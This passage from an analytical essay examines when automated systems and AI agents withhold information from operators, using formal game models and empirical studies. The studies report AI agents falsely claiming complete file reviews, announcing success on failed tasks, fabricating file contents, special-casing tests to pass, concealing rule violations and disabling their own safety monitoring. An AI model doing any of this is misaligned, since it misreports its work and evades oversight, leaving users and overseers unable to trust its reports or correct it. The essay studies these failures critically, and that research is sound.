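A heartbeat can't make up for letting the system choose which faults to report. Suppose the channel fails independently, as before, but the system withholds one in five of the faults it detects because it judges them unimportant. The chance of a fault given silence is then 0.214%, about 14 times as high as under strict reporting. A heartbeat lowers that chance only to 0.210%, because it confirms that the channel works but not that the system judged the fault correctly. Withholding faults does no harm if they really are trivial, but the operator can know that only if she has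 some other reason to trust the reporting policy.

The reliability standard *TOP-010-1* requires electricity grid operators to have a monitor that notifies their staff when the alarm software fails, and NERC has the same requirement for the coordinators who oversee them. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives as examples heartbeat monitors and watchdogs, which are timers that raise an alert unless a working program keeps resetting them. It adds that the monitor must keep working if the alarm software stalls.

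The message also has to pass through the part that might fail. A heartbeat from FirstEnergy's server after the restart would have shown that the computer was running, even though the alarm software on it was still locked up. A harmless test alarm, sent from a substation through the alarm software to the operator's screen, would have revealed the problem.

Bainbridge asked who notices when an alarm system stops working. Adding a monitor seems to leave the same problem, since the monitor can fail too. A heartbeat, which is a message sent at regular intervals, partly avoids this because the message stops if the sender, the cable or the alarm software fails, and its absence serves as a warning. Somebody or something still has to notice that the message has stopped, so a company may also need to test the receiving end periodically.

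### Which reports the argument requires

The four premises support two duties. The system must not erase what it has registered, and it must report every event in certain defined classes, even those it judges unimportant. If it erases items, nobody can later find out how many of its errors it had not treated as uncertain. The defined classes cover the situations in which its judgement is least reliable or its silence most misleading, such as compensation close to its limit, disagreement between sensors and failure of the reporting channel.

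Strict reporting allows the system to keep some items off the main screen. An operator loses real authority when she can't read the reports she gets, just as she does when reports never reach her. The system needs to alert her within seconds when compensation is about to run out, but many other items can wait. It can rank and group those, as long as each one appears where she can find it and in time for her to use it.

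Strict reporting depends heavily on how the classes are worded. A rule to report every *significant* correction lets the system decide which corrections are significant, which restores the discretion that strict reporting was meant to remove. The system has no such discretion if it must report every correction that uses more than half the available range, although the engineers who chose one half may have chosen badly.

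## Formal models of when a system withholds

The arguments for wide discretion and for strict reporting both depend on what a capable system would do with its freedom. Computer scientists and economists have studied this with small mathematical games, in which they can change a system's goals (the quantity its choices maximise) while leaving its knowledge the same. In several of these games, a system with exactly the operator's goals still hides things from her, although a better way of communicating would usually make the hiding unnecessary.

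### Hiding as a way of telling

In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI system are both scored on how well things turn out for the person, but only she knows exactly what she values. The game is *partially observable* if each of them may see only part of the situation. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked whether the best possible system would ever interfere with what the person sees. A system *interferes* if it could have done something else that had the same effect on the world but gave her more information. One view gives her more information than another if she could produce the second from the first by deleting details or adding noise, but couldn't produce the first from the second. Filtering out an alarm fits this definition because an operator with the full list could cross out that alarm, but one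 with the shortened list couldn't restore it.

In the first example from Emmons and colleagues, the best system reveals its own failures. It installs software on a remote machine, which keeps no log unless the system switches logging on. The installation works half the time. The operator then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. If the system switches on the log first, she runs the experiment only after a success, so she gains 0.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues also prove that a system never needs to interfere with what the operator observes if it knows nothing beyond what she can see.

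The result changes when the system has information that the operator lacks. Suppose she asks which versions of a program are available. Six are, but only two of them work with her other software. The system has this information and she doesn't. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. If she picks at random from the full list, she has a one in three chance of choosing a version that works. If the system hides the four that don't work, she is certain to choose one that does, even if she has no idea that anything was hidden. In this game, every best solution requires the system to hide versions.

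The system hides the four incompatible versions only because it has no other way to tell the user what it knows. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the system can also send unlimited messages that take no time or effort, there is always a best solution in which it hides nothing. In this example, it could leave all six versions on the list and mark four as incompatible. They add that real messages take time and effort to read, and that people and systems sometimes misunderstand each other, so they expect the problem to persist even where a system can send text.

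The marked list has another advantage, which doesn't appear in the game because the system there is always right about which versions work. If the system's compatibility data were out of date, an operator who saw a version marked "incompatible" could question the mark or try the version anyway. With the shortened list, she might try every version on it, fail each time and conclude that no version works.

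### Single acts and known policies

It is a classic theorem that free information never harms a rational person who decides alone, because she can always ignore it. The version list seems to contradict this, since the operator does better with a shorter list. Emmons and colleagues resolve this by distinguishing a single act of hiding from a policy of hiding that the operator knows about.

If she knows only that some versions are missing, she learns less from the shortened list than from the full one. But if she knows that the system always removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns from the shortened list which versions work, which she couldn't learn from the full list. Each removal is then interference when considered alone, but the policy as a whole is not. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best solution in which the system's policy as a whole doesn't interfere.

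The policy definition also covers omissions. If a robot knows that a door is locked, trying the handle in view of the operator would only show her that it is locked. Not trying the handle therefore counts as interference.

An operator who knows the system's policy and the rest of the game can work out correct probabilities even when the system withholds information. She is less certain than she would be with full information, but she isn't misled. This is a good argument for telling operators what their systems leave out. It is easiest to apply to fixed rules, such as the list of warnings that an Airbus holds back during take-off, but nobody can write out the policy of a large learned model that way. Emmons and colleagues show that well-founded probabilities over the possible policies would be enough, but somebody has to obtain them, and they have to remain valid when conditions in the plant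 change.

A system may also have a reason to interfere with what the operator sees when it has no private facts to pass on, because doing so can reveal her preferences. In one example, she chooses between two computers that both rely on ordinary processors. The system makes one look as if it has graphics chips, observes which she picks, and uses the result in a later choice worth ten times as much to her. This false reporting is for her benefit, but it is unnecessary if the two can exchange messages, because she can state her preference. The example also does not account for the loss of trust if she discovered the deception, which would give her reason to doubt every later display.

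### When a summary beats the manual

Even when a system and a person know the same facts, the system may do better by showing the person less if that person makes mistakes. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, an operator must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth nothing, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A manual shows which setting is better and by how much. If she sees only a short summary, she learns which setting is better and expects it to be worth 4.

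The model assumes that people make more mistakes when less depends on the choice. If the better setting seems to be worth *d* more than the other, the chance that she picks it is

$$P = \frac{e^{\beta d}}{e^{\beta d} + 1}$$

where *β* measures how reliably she chooses. With *β* at 1, a reader of the summary picks the better setting 98.2% of the time. A reader of the manual does so 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, but only 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1. Their average gains are:

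$$\text{Summary: } 4 \times 0.982 \approx 3.93$$

$$\text{Manual: } \tfrac{1}{2}(7 \times 0.999) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 \times 0.731) \approx 3.86$$

The summary wins because it doesn't reveal when the choice hardly matters, so the reader never becomes careless. Its advantage is less than 2%, and it depends on how reliable she is:

| Reliability (*β*) | Average gain from the summary | Average gain from the manual |
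|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.94 |

The least reliable reader does better with the manual than with the summary. Emmons and colleagues prove that this holds in general for people whose choices are close to random. Such a reader often picks the wrong setting even when a lot is at stake, and learning that the better setting is worth 7 makes her noticeably more likely to pick it.

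The example is therefore weak support for shortening reports to tired operators. Emmons and colleagues say that the manual is longer and easier to misread, but the formula doesn't include its length. A model of overload would have to make the reader less reliable when she has more to read. If the manual lowered her *β* from 1 to 0.5 and the summary didn't, she would gain 3.71 from the manual and 3.93 from the summary, more than tripling the summary's advantage. The summary also leaves out how much is at stake, which she might need to know for another decision, such as whether to call an engineer.

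### What hiding gains and what it destroys

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which an operator chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The operator can see the first number for every product, and the system can see the second number for some of them. The system can't tell her its numbers. It can only hide a product from her, which has the drawback of removing her own information about that product. They ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

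When the operator chose almost at random, the system did best by hiding four of the five products and so making the choice for her, even though it knew less than she did. The more reliable she was, the more hiding too many products hurt the result. Each extra hidden product lowered the average result if the system had no information of its own, but when it had more information, hiding more products improved the result, up to a point.

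For an operator who always picks the best product she can see, the averages can be calculated exactly:

| Products hidden | System sees none of its numbers | System sees all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Hiding two or three products raises the result from 1.33 to 1.42 if the system is fully informed. If the system could tell her its five numbers instead, she could add them to her own and would get 1.48 on average. Hiding products therefore achieves a little over half the gain of telling her the numbers.

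### Asking the operator, or going ahead

Asking the operator can also convey information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a system that can act immediately, switch itself off or ask the operator, who then either lets it act or switches it off. The system and the operator have the same goals, and asking itself carries no penalty.

In their main example, the system has a piece of code that should delete some files. The operator knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The system knows only whether the code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

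| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the system always asks, the operator learns nothing about the code from being asked. She refuses with version 1.0, because running the code would lose 1 on average, and agrees with version 2.0, because running it would gain 2 on average. The average payoff over all four cases is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

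The pair do better if the system runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Each question is then more informative, because the operator can infer from it that the code is new. She refuses with version 1.0 and agrees with version 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4.

If either side could tell the other everything it knew, they would run the code only in the two good cases and average 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the operator can pass on everything she observes, the system can decide alone without loss, and if the system can pass on everything it observes, it can leave every decision to her. This result is as good a reason to inform the operator fully and let her decide as it is to give the system wide discretion. The game can't show which is better, because it leaves out errors and the time it takes to communicate.

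More messages can lead a system to ask less when communication is partial. In another example, the system may observe any of three situations, one common and two rare.

| Different messages the system can send | When it asks the operator | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One, which tells her nothing | Always | 7.5 |
| Two | Only in the two rare situations | 9.75 |
| Three | Always | 10.25 |

When the system can send two messages, its best plan is to use them to tell the rare situations apart and to act without asking in the common one. Both sides gain from the extra message, but the operator has a say in far fewer cases. A company that adds a short comment field to its system's requests therefore can't assume that the system will consult people more often.

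These plans work only if the operator draws the right conclusion from being asked. Garber and colleagues also considered an operator who ignores what the question implies. Giving this operator more information about the situation can make the result worse, so a helpful system might have reason to keep her less informed. They cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand usually thought only one or two steps ahead about what others would do.

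*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example of the harm this can do. A warehouse robot is about to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and the load will probably fall, but the operator can't see this from the floor. To her, a safe grasp is worth 430 and a hazardous one −840. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the grasp's expected value to her is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. If she treats the robot's request for oversight as routine, she will let it continue. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load falls.

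The failure disappears if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then stops the grasp as soon as the robot asks. Without that understanding, she would intervene only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above about 34%. Tong concludes that designers should make requests credible, for example by keeping them rare. Besides making people careless about the requests they receive, approval fatigue could therefore remove a system's reason to make the important ones, if the system has learned how people respond.

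Tong's robot has very few options, however. It can't refuse the grasp or report that the bracket is broken, as a real robot might. The operator would find a request that gave the reason easier to believe than one that didn't, and could send somebody to look at the shelf.

### What remains of a report when goals differ

A system's goals may differ slightly from the operator's. Its supplier might want stronger responses to faults than the operator does, because it fears blame for an accident, or milder ones, because shutdowns make its product look unreliable. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information a sender can convey despite such a difference when messages are free and the receiver can't check them. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*.

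Suppose the severity of a fault is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The system knows the number and sends a report, and the operator chooses how strongly to respond. She wants the response to equal the severity, and her loss is the square of the difference. The system's ideal response is higher than the severity by a fixed *bias*, *b*, and its loss is the square of the difference between the actual response and that ideal. Both sides know the bias.

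With a bias of 0.05, exact reports don't stay credible. If the operator believed them, the system would report a severity of 0.40 as 0.45. She would learn to subtract 0.05, and the system would then have to exaggerate more to get the response its objective favors. Only a few broad grades remain credible, because reporting one grade higher would produce a much stronger response than that objective favors.

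Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, part of an MIT course, shows how to find the grades. A fault exactly on the boundary between two grades must leave the system indifferent between them, which makes each grade 4*b* wider than the one below. With a bias of 0.05, that is 0.2. If the lowest of three grades has width *w*, then

$$w + (w + 0.2) + (w + 0.4) = 1$$

so *w* is about 0.133, and the boundaries are at 0.133 and 0.467. The operator responds to each grade with its midpoint. At the first boundary the system would like a response of 0.183, which is equally far from the midpoints of the two lowest grades, 0.067 and 0.3. A fourth grade is impossible because the lowest would need a negative width. At a bias of 0.25, even two grades no longer fit, and the reports convey nothing.

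The same calculation works in reverse for a system that prefers milder responses. A bias of 0.05 in that direction puts the boundaries at 0.533 and 0.867. The word "minor" then covers everything from a trivial fault to one just above the midpoint of the scale, so even a small difference in goals causes a serious loss of information.

The system also loses by reporting only in grades. With three grades, the operator's average loss is 0.0159 and the system's is 0.0184. If the system could commit in advance to exact reports, the operator's loss would fall to zero and its own to 0.0025. The sender in Sobel and Crawford's model can't make this commitment, and Wolitzky notes that more outcomes become possible when a sender can commit to a disclosure policy. A strict reporting rule built into the system could provide that commitment, provided that a later update can't remove it without the operator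 noticing.

The result also depends on severity being a continuous scale, on which the system can exaggerate slightly. If a valve can only be open (0) or shut (1), the system can't exaggerate slightly. With the same kind of losses, it would report the valve's state truthfully as long as its bias was no more than 0.5. Reports of distinct events should therefore be harder to distort than severity scores.

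Giving the operator her own instruments may not solve the problem. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) extended the model to a receiver with an imperfect but unbiased signal of her own, and found that this can make the sender's reports less informative. An operator with a separate pressure gauge still learns something from it, but she may learn less from the system's reports, which would offset some of the gauge's value.

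### Evidence the operator can check

Reports become much more informative if the system can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Grossman and Milgrom each published a model of this kind in 1981, and Wolitzky contrasts such models with cheap talk.

Suppose a supplier's monitoring system gives every pump a condition score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. It can show the operator the true score or stay silent, and it benefits when she believes the score is high. If she assumed that a pump with no score was average, the system would show every score above 50 and hide the rest. The hidden scores would then average 25, so once she realised this, the system would show every score above 25. The same reasoning applies at 12.5 and so on, until she takes silence to mean a score of 0 and the system has no reason to hide any higher score.

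This breaks down if the system may have no score to report. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the sensor has produced no reading, and the operator can't tell when that has happened. The system can then withhold every score below about 18, because she can't distinguish those pumps from the ones with no reading. If the chance of a missing reading is 20%, it can withhold every score below about 31. A separate signal that a score exists would let her tell a withheld score from a missing one, much as a heartbeat signal shows that a channel is still working.

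Operators may also not be sceptical of silence. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators took a lack of alarms as evidence that the grid was fine. That habit is natural where silence is normal, but in the pump example it would let the system hide every score below 50. When thousands of devices are silent at once, an operator can treat silence as bad news only for reports she expects at a known time, such as a daily condition score.

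### Handing over the decision

If a biased system won't report precisely, the operator could let it choose the response itself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal does better to delegate the decision to a better-informed agent than to ask the agent for information, as long as their conflict of interest isn't too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. In the severity example, if the operator delegates, the system's response is wrong by exactly the bias, so her loss is *b*². If she keeps the decision, her loss depends on how broad the grades are.

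| Bias | Credible grades | Operator's loss if she decides | Operator's loss if she delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

Delegation is better until the bias reaches about 0.29, which is higher than the level at which reports stop conveying any information. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This seems to count against human oversight in general, since an operator's power to override a system is a kind of veto.

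But the agent in the severity example always knows the true state. Operators keep the power to override mainly because a system may be wrong about the plant, and the table leaves out the benefit of catching such errors. An operator who caught even a few large mistakes could easily make up for a loss of 0.0159.

The argument for delegation supports letting a system act on its own, but not letting it withhold information. Once the operator has handed over a decision, the system has less reason to distort its report, because the report no longer affects the response. She could let the system respond to small faults and still require an exact account of each one afterwards. If she uses those accounts to decide whether to take the decision back, the system again has a reason to distort them, so she would need some way to check them.

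### Assumptions that fail in a control room

All these models assume that each side knows the rules of the game, including the system's bias in the severity example. In practice, an operator has to guess that bias. Suppose she thinks the system prefers responses that are milder by 0.05, when the true figure is 0.15. She will interpret "minor" as a severity below 0.533, but the system will use the word for anything up to 0.633. It will use "severe" only for faults above 0.967, though she thinks the grade begins at 0.867. A single report would not reveal her mistake, but she might discover it by comparing many reports with what inspectors later found.

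The models also assume that the system's observations, or at least its probabilities, are correct. This rules out the kind of error that most worries supporters of strict reporting, such as mistaking a leak for sensor drift. The models can show that a well-informed system with the right goals sometimes has good reason to hide things, but not that a particular system is well informed. Adding errors wouldn't automatically favour strict reporting, since the operator makes errors too. But keeping withheld items where she can look them up would then have a value that these models don't count.

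Most of the examples cover a single decision with a known list of options. But in a control room, an item that is useless now may matter in an hour, when a second pump fails or the next shift has to work out what happened. In the version list example, a hidden entry is assumed to be worthless once the operator has installed a version that works. A maintenance engineer might still want the full list the following week, after somebody has upgraded the rest of the software.

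The formal models also treat the bias, *b*, as a single known number. A learned system may behave as if it had a bias that nobody chose, and that bias may differ between tasks. Its developers then have to estimate *b* from how the system reports, because they can't get it from the specification.

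## How AI agents report on their own work

AI agents built on language models are the clearest case of systems with a reporting bias that nobody chose. Engineers can read the rules that determine what a refinery's control system reports. An agent learns in training both to choose its own steps and to report on them, and what it learns is spread across billions of numerical parameters, so nobody can tell from reading them which failures it will mention. Researchers can instead run the agent many times and compare its reports with records of what it did. They did a good deal of this testing in 2025 and 2026, and found that agents often leave their shortcomings out of their reports or deny them.

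### Delegated discretion

When people rely on a seat belt or a smoke sensor, they delegate an action to it. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people who use AI agents also delegate *discretion*, meaning the judgement about which procedure to follow. The user states a goal, and the agent makes a plan and carries it out. Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". An agent usually has reporting discretion too, meaning that it decides what the user hears about its choice of method, so it can leave the user unaware of a choice they might have objected to.

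Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory normally averages each fly's speed and then averages those figures across the group. The agent's results fell within the allowed margin of error, so it would have passed a check of the output alone. When the scientists reviewed its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. With a different recording, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

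The scientists hardly needed to know about the shortcut on the decision reading, because the numbers were right, but they did on the oversight reading, because the shortcut affected how far they could trust the agent with the next recording.

They found the shortcut because they had a record of the agent's steps and took the time to study it. Users often have such a record but lack the time to read it. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to name two cities where US presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer the question.

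Passi also wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, with Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh. They argue that builders design agents around the agent rather than the user, so that agents show their work "on their own terms". The user has to supervise the agent using what it shows her, when it shows her. In their view, keeping a person in the loop helps only if she can see what the agent is doing without relying on the agent to show her.

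Many agents keep a full log, so they can fairly be defended against the charge of filtering information out. But if the log is too long to read, most users will depend on the agent's summary, and how much information they miss will depend on the summary's accuracy.

### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured overclaiming in twelve models. They gave agents five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. All tasks were feasible, and the files fitted within every model's input limit. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers checked the record of each run to see which files the agent had covered. They counted a file as covered if the agent had received even one line that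 appeared in no other file.

Agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), and they disclosed this in only 152 of the 774 reports. A reviewer may have good reasons to skip a file, but can still mention it in the report.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Falsely claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
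| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| All twelve models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

When its reviews were incomplete, Grok-4.6 mostly withheld this by leaving out the gap. Claude Fable 5 almost never did that, but it falsely reported full coverage in 39 of its 53 incomplete reviews.

In this experiment, agents admitted no gap in 988 reports, but only 366 of those reports (37%) came from runs that had covered every file. A user who took such a report to mean that the review was complete would usually have been wrong.

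Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and the gaps also affected how many the agents found. Agents that covered every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed to have done so missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their users knew to look further.

In a separate experiment with six of the models, the researchers required agents to split the work among helper agents. Coverage improved, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model.

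These rates shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results for Claude models look worse.

### Broken tools and failed refunds

Agents also misreport tasks they can't complete as asked. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with an obstacle such as a broken tool or a missing file. Without a working tool for opening a file, GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5% of cases and Kimi K2 in 97.5%. Some agents answered from a similarly named file without saying so. Others made up the contents of a file they couldn't download, saved the fake and presented it as the original. Newer models have since replaced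 most of those tested, so the exact rates are out of date.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from eight model families. In 1,730 of them the agent failed at the task, for instance by never issuing a refund. The agent's last message still claimed success in 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's, the lowest and highest rates in the study. The Qwen model writes out long reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that it used this reasoning to argue that an action must have worked, without checking.

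Agents falsely announced success in 45% to 48% of failures in airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of failures in telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Agents may report more accurately when somebody can check. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because the study had just one industry where the customer could check, with 15 false announcements, and telecoms tasks may differ from the others in other ways.

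### Reports in everyday coding

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early.

This figure is a share of complaints, so it can't show how often agents misreport. If a developer believed a false report, the episode isn't in the data. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of episodes that drew complaints fell, while the share of them that involved misreporting rose. That rise isn't statistically significant within either code editor sessions or command-line sessions alone, which makes it less certain.

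An agent can also misstate something it has just read. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which an agent worked on the Azure SDK for Java, a library of code for Microsoft's cloud services. About eight minutes in, the agent reported that the project lacked a step to set up authenticated access for npm, a program that installs JavaScript packages. The agent had already read the source code, which contained that step before the installation command. A developer who trusted the report might have spent time adding the step again.

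The agent reported what it had found, and the report was wrong, but nothing in the record suggests that it was concealing anything. Such errors seem to be common. Yan and colleagues identified 161 errors in 163 sessions, and 111 of them were false statements about the project or its environment rather than invalid actions. The labels are provisional, and the researchers excluded sessions that they couldn't fully reconstruct. Still, a rule that makes agents report more would not correct a false statement that the agent treats as true.

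### After an agent breaks a rule

Supporters of strict reporting expect a system that goes wrong to be bad at reporting it. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) offers some support. It examined the final reports of twelve models after they had broken a rule in simulated office work. The six models that broke rules most often disclosed the violation in only 1 to 9 of their 19 or 20 cases, while each of the other six disclosed it in most of theirs. Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed compliance in 12 of 20 cases, and Muse Glimmer 30B did so in 12 of 19.

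Many reports neither disclosed nor denied that the agent had broken a rule. In 9 of 20 cases, gpt-oss-120b described what it had done without mentioning the violation. Users can spot the violation in such a report if they remember the rule, but probably won't if they have forgotten it.

A model's behaviour can also change a good deal from one version to the next. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) gave 44 model versions short programming tasks with five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions, so no honest solution could pass all five. Agents cheated in 64% of the 2,640 attempts, most often by writing a special case for the input in the faulty test. Such a solution misleads a user who sees only that all the tests passed.

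The model version accounted for 44% of the variation in cheating, while the task and the pressure on the agent together accounted for 5%. In several model families, a new version cheated far less than the one before it, so a company that updates its agent can't assume that what it learned about the old version still applies.

### Why training leaves reporting to chance

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may teach agents to overstate their work, although they didn't test this. If an evaluator sees only the final report, an agent that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims the work is complete. Training would then discourage admissions and, in the terms of the cheap-talk model, give the agent a bias towards good news.

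Admissions can become unreliable even without such a penalty. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small language model that had learned from examples to admit when it failed to solve an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained it further on such puzzles, rewarding correct solutions but not admissions, and repeated the whole process 20 times.

| After training | Lowest of 20 runs | Highest of 20 runs |
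|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 34% | 49% |
| Failures admitted | 26% | 90% |

The 20 models were about equally good at the puzzles but differed widely in how often they reported their failures. Even when the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which slightly alters rounding, the share of failures reported ranged from 19% to 85%. Two versions of an agent could therefore score similarly on a skill test even if one did not report most of its failures.

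The model in the main experiment had 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial agent is likely to have. Admissions also varied widely across eight runs with a 32-billion-parameter model, but so did the share of puzzles solved. Those runs are therefore weaker evidence that reporting is less stable than skill.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether the instability was specific to admissions. They trained the model to use the phrase "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to use it. After further training, the model used the phrase in 0 to 90% of its answers, depending on the run. They then added a marker to each prompt that determined whether the phrase should appear, and by the end of training the model followed the rule perfectly in 19 of 20 runs.

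This result favours strict reporting of defined events over a general habit of candour, because training seems to preserve a behaviour better when it has a clear trigger. But a model often can't detect its own failures as easily as a marker in the prompt. The result is therefore most encouraging for events with an obvious sign, such as a tool returning an error.

Another remedy was to penalise the model for drifting away from its original behaviour on failed puzzles. Admissions became much more consistent from run to run, but the small models solved fewer puzzles.

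### Training models to own up

Developers can also reward admissions directly. In its work on *confessions*, OpenAI trains a model to admit its violations after finishing a task. Feng and colleagues class this as a reporting channel with its own explicit reward. The separate reward matters because training will discourage admissions if they lower the task score.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) studies models that pursue a hidden objective. The researchers give a model an open task and a secret one, and tell it to keep the secret one confidential. The tasks run for 20 to 150 turns. The researchers chose secret objectives that an outside monitor would find hard to detect, because an admission is most useful in those cases.

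According to *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models can learn both to admit hidden objectives and to confess violations, but these reports depend on a model's still unreliable ability to report its own internal states. In the tests with secret objectives, the objective is written in the model's instructions, so the model has a definite fact to admit. The agent that overlooked the npm step had nothing comparable to confess. This training should therefore work best for faults the model has noticed, and may miss many that come from misreading.

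Registering a fault may not be enough to make a model report it consistently, either. Feng and colleagues inserted a message telling the model that its last attempt was wrong, but this made its admissions no more consistent than starting a new paragraph, which was how reports began in its training examples. Supplying the first few words of a report had a larger effect.

An earlier attempt by OpenAI shows that such training can have only a narrow benefit. Smyth and colleagues write that OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews were misleading. The training may well have helped with impossible tasks, but the file reviews were long tasks that could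 be completed.

### What an instruction leaves to the agent

Users can also tell an agent to be open about its failures, but Guo and colleagues found that this reduced concealment only slightly. The prompts in the file-review experiment asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its work, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

The report's format also seems to matter. Guo and colleagues found more concealment when the agent had to follow a strict output format or do several tasks in a row. An agent that must answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter has no place to write that the file wouldn't open. A required field for problems would at least provide one, and the effect of supplying the first words of a report suggests that such a prompt could help.

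The agent also has to interpret its instructions. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that an agent had taken an instruction not to send messages as a reason to silence safety alerts. Agents can misread ordinary requests in a similar way. If a user asks for a short summary, for example, an agent may leave out the list of files it didn't open.

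An instruction's wording determines how much judgement it leaves to the agent. "Tell me about anything important" leaves nearly all of it to the agent, while "List every file you did not open" leaves very little and produces a list the user can compare with the record of the run. But she has to think of unopened files before the agent starts, and the biologists would have needed to anticipate that an agent might use one fly to represent all the flies.

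## Testing whether a system's silence can be trusted

Operators cannot ask in advance about everything a system might leave out, so they also have to decide how far to trust its silence.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Relying on a machine is a behaviour, which trust guides but doesn't fully determine. Trust is *warranted* if it leads people to rely on a system about as much as its reliability justifies. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system too much, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

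Lee and See add that people can trust one function of a machine and doubt another. An operator can likewise trust a system's alarms without trusting its silence.

### Acting on alarms and resting easy without them

Joachim Meyer named the two kinds of trust in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). *Compliance* is acting on an alarm when it sounds. *Reliance*, in Meyer's narrower sense of the word, is taking no precautions as long as there is no alarm. A technician who hurries to the pump whenever its alarm sounds and never looks at it otherwise is doing both.

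*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, explains that compliance should depend on how many alarms are real, and reliance on how often silence means that nothing is wrong. In the earlier example of a detector whose alarms were 95% false, only one silence in 97,903 hid a fault. Its operator had good reason to doubt any single alarm, but almost no reason to worry when she heard nothing.

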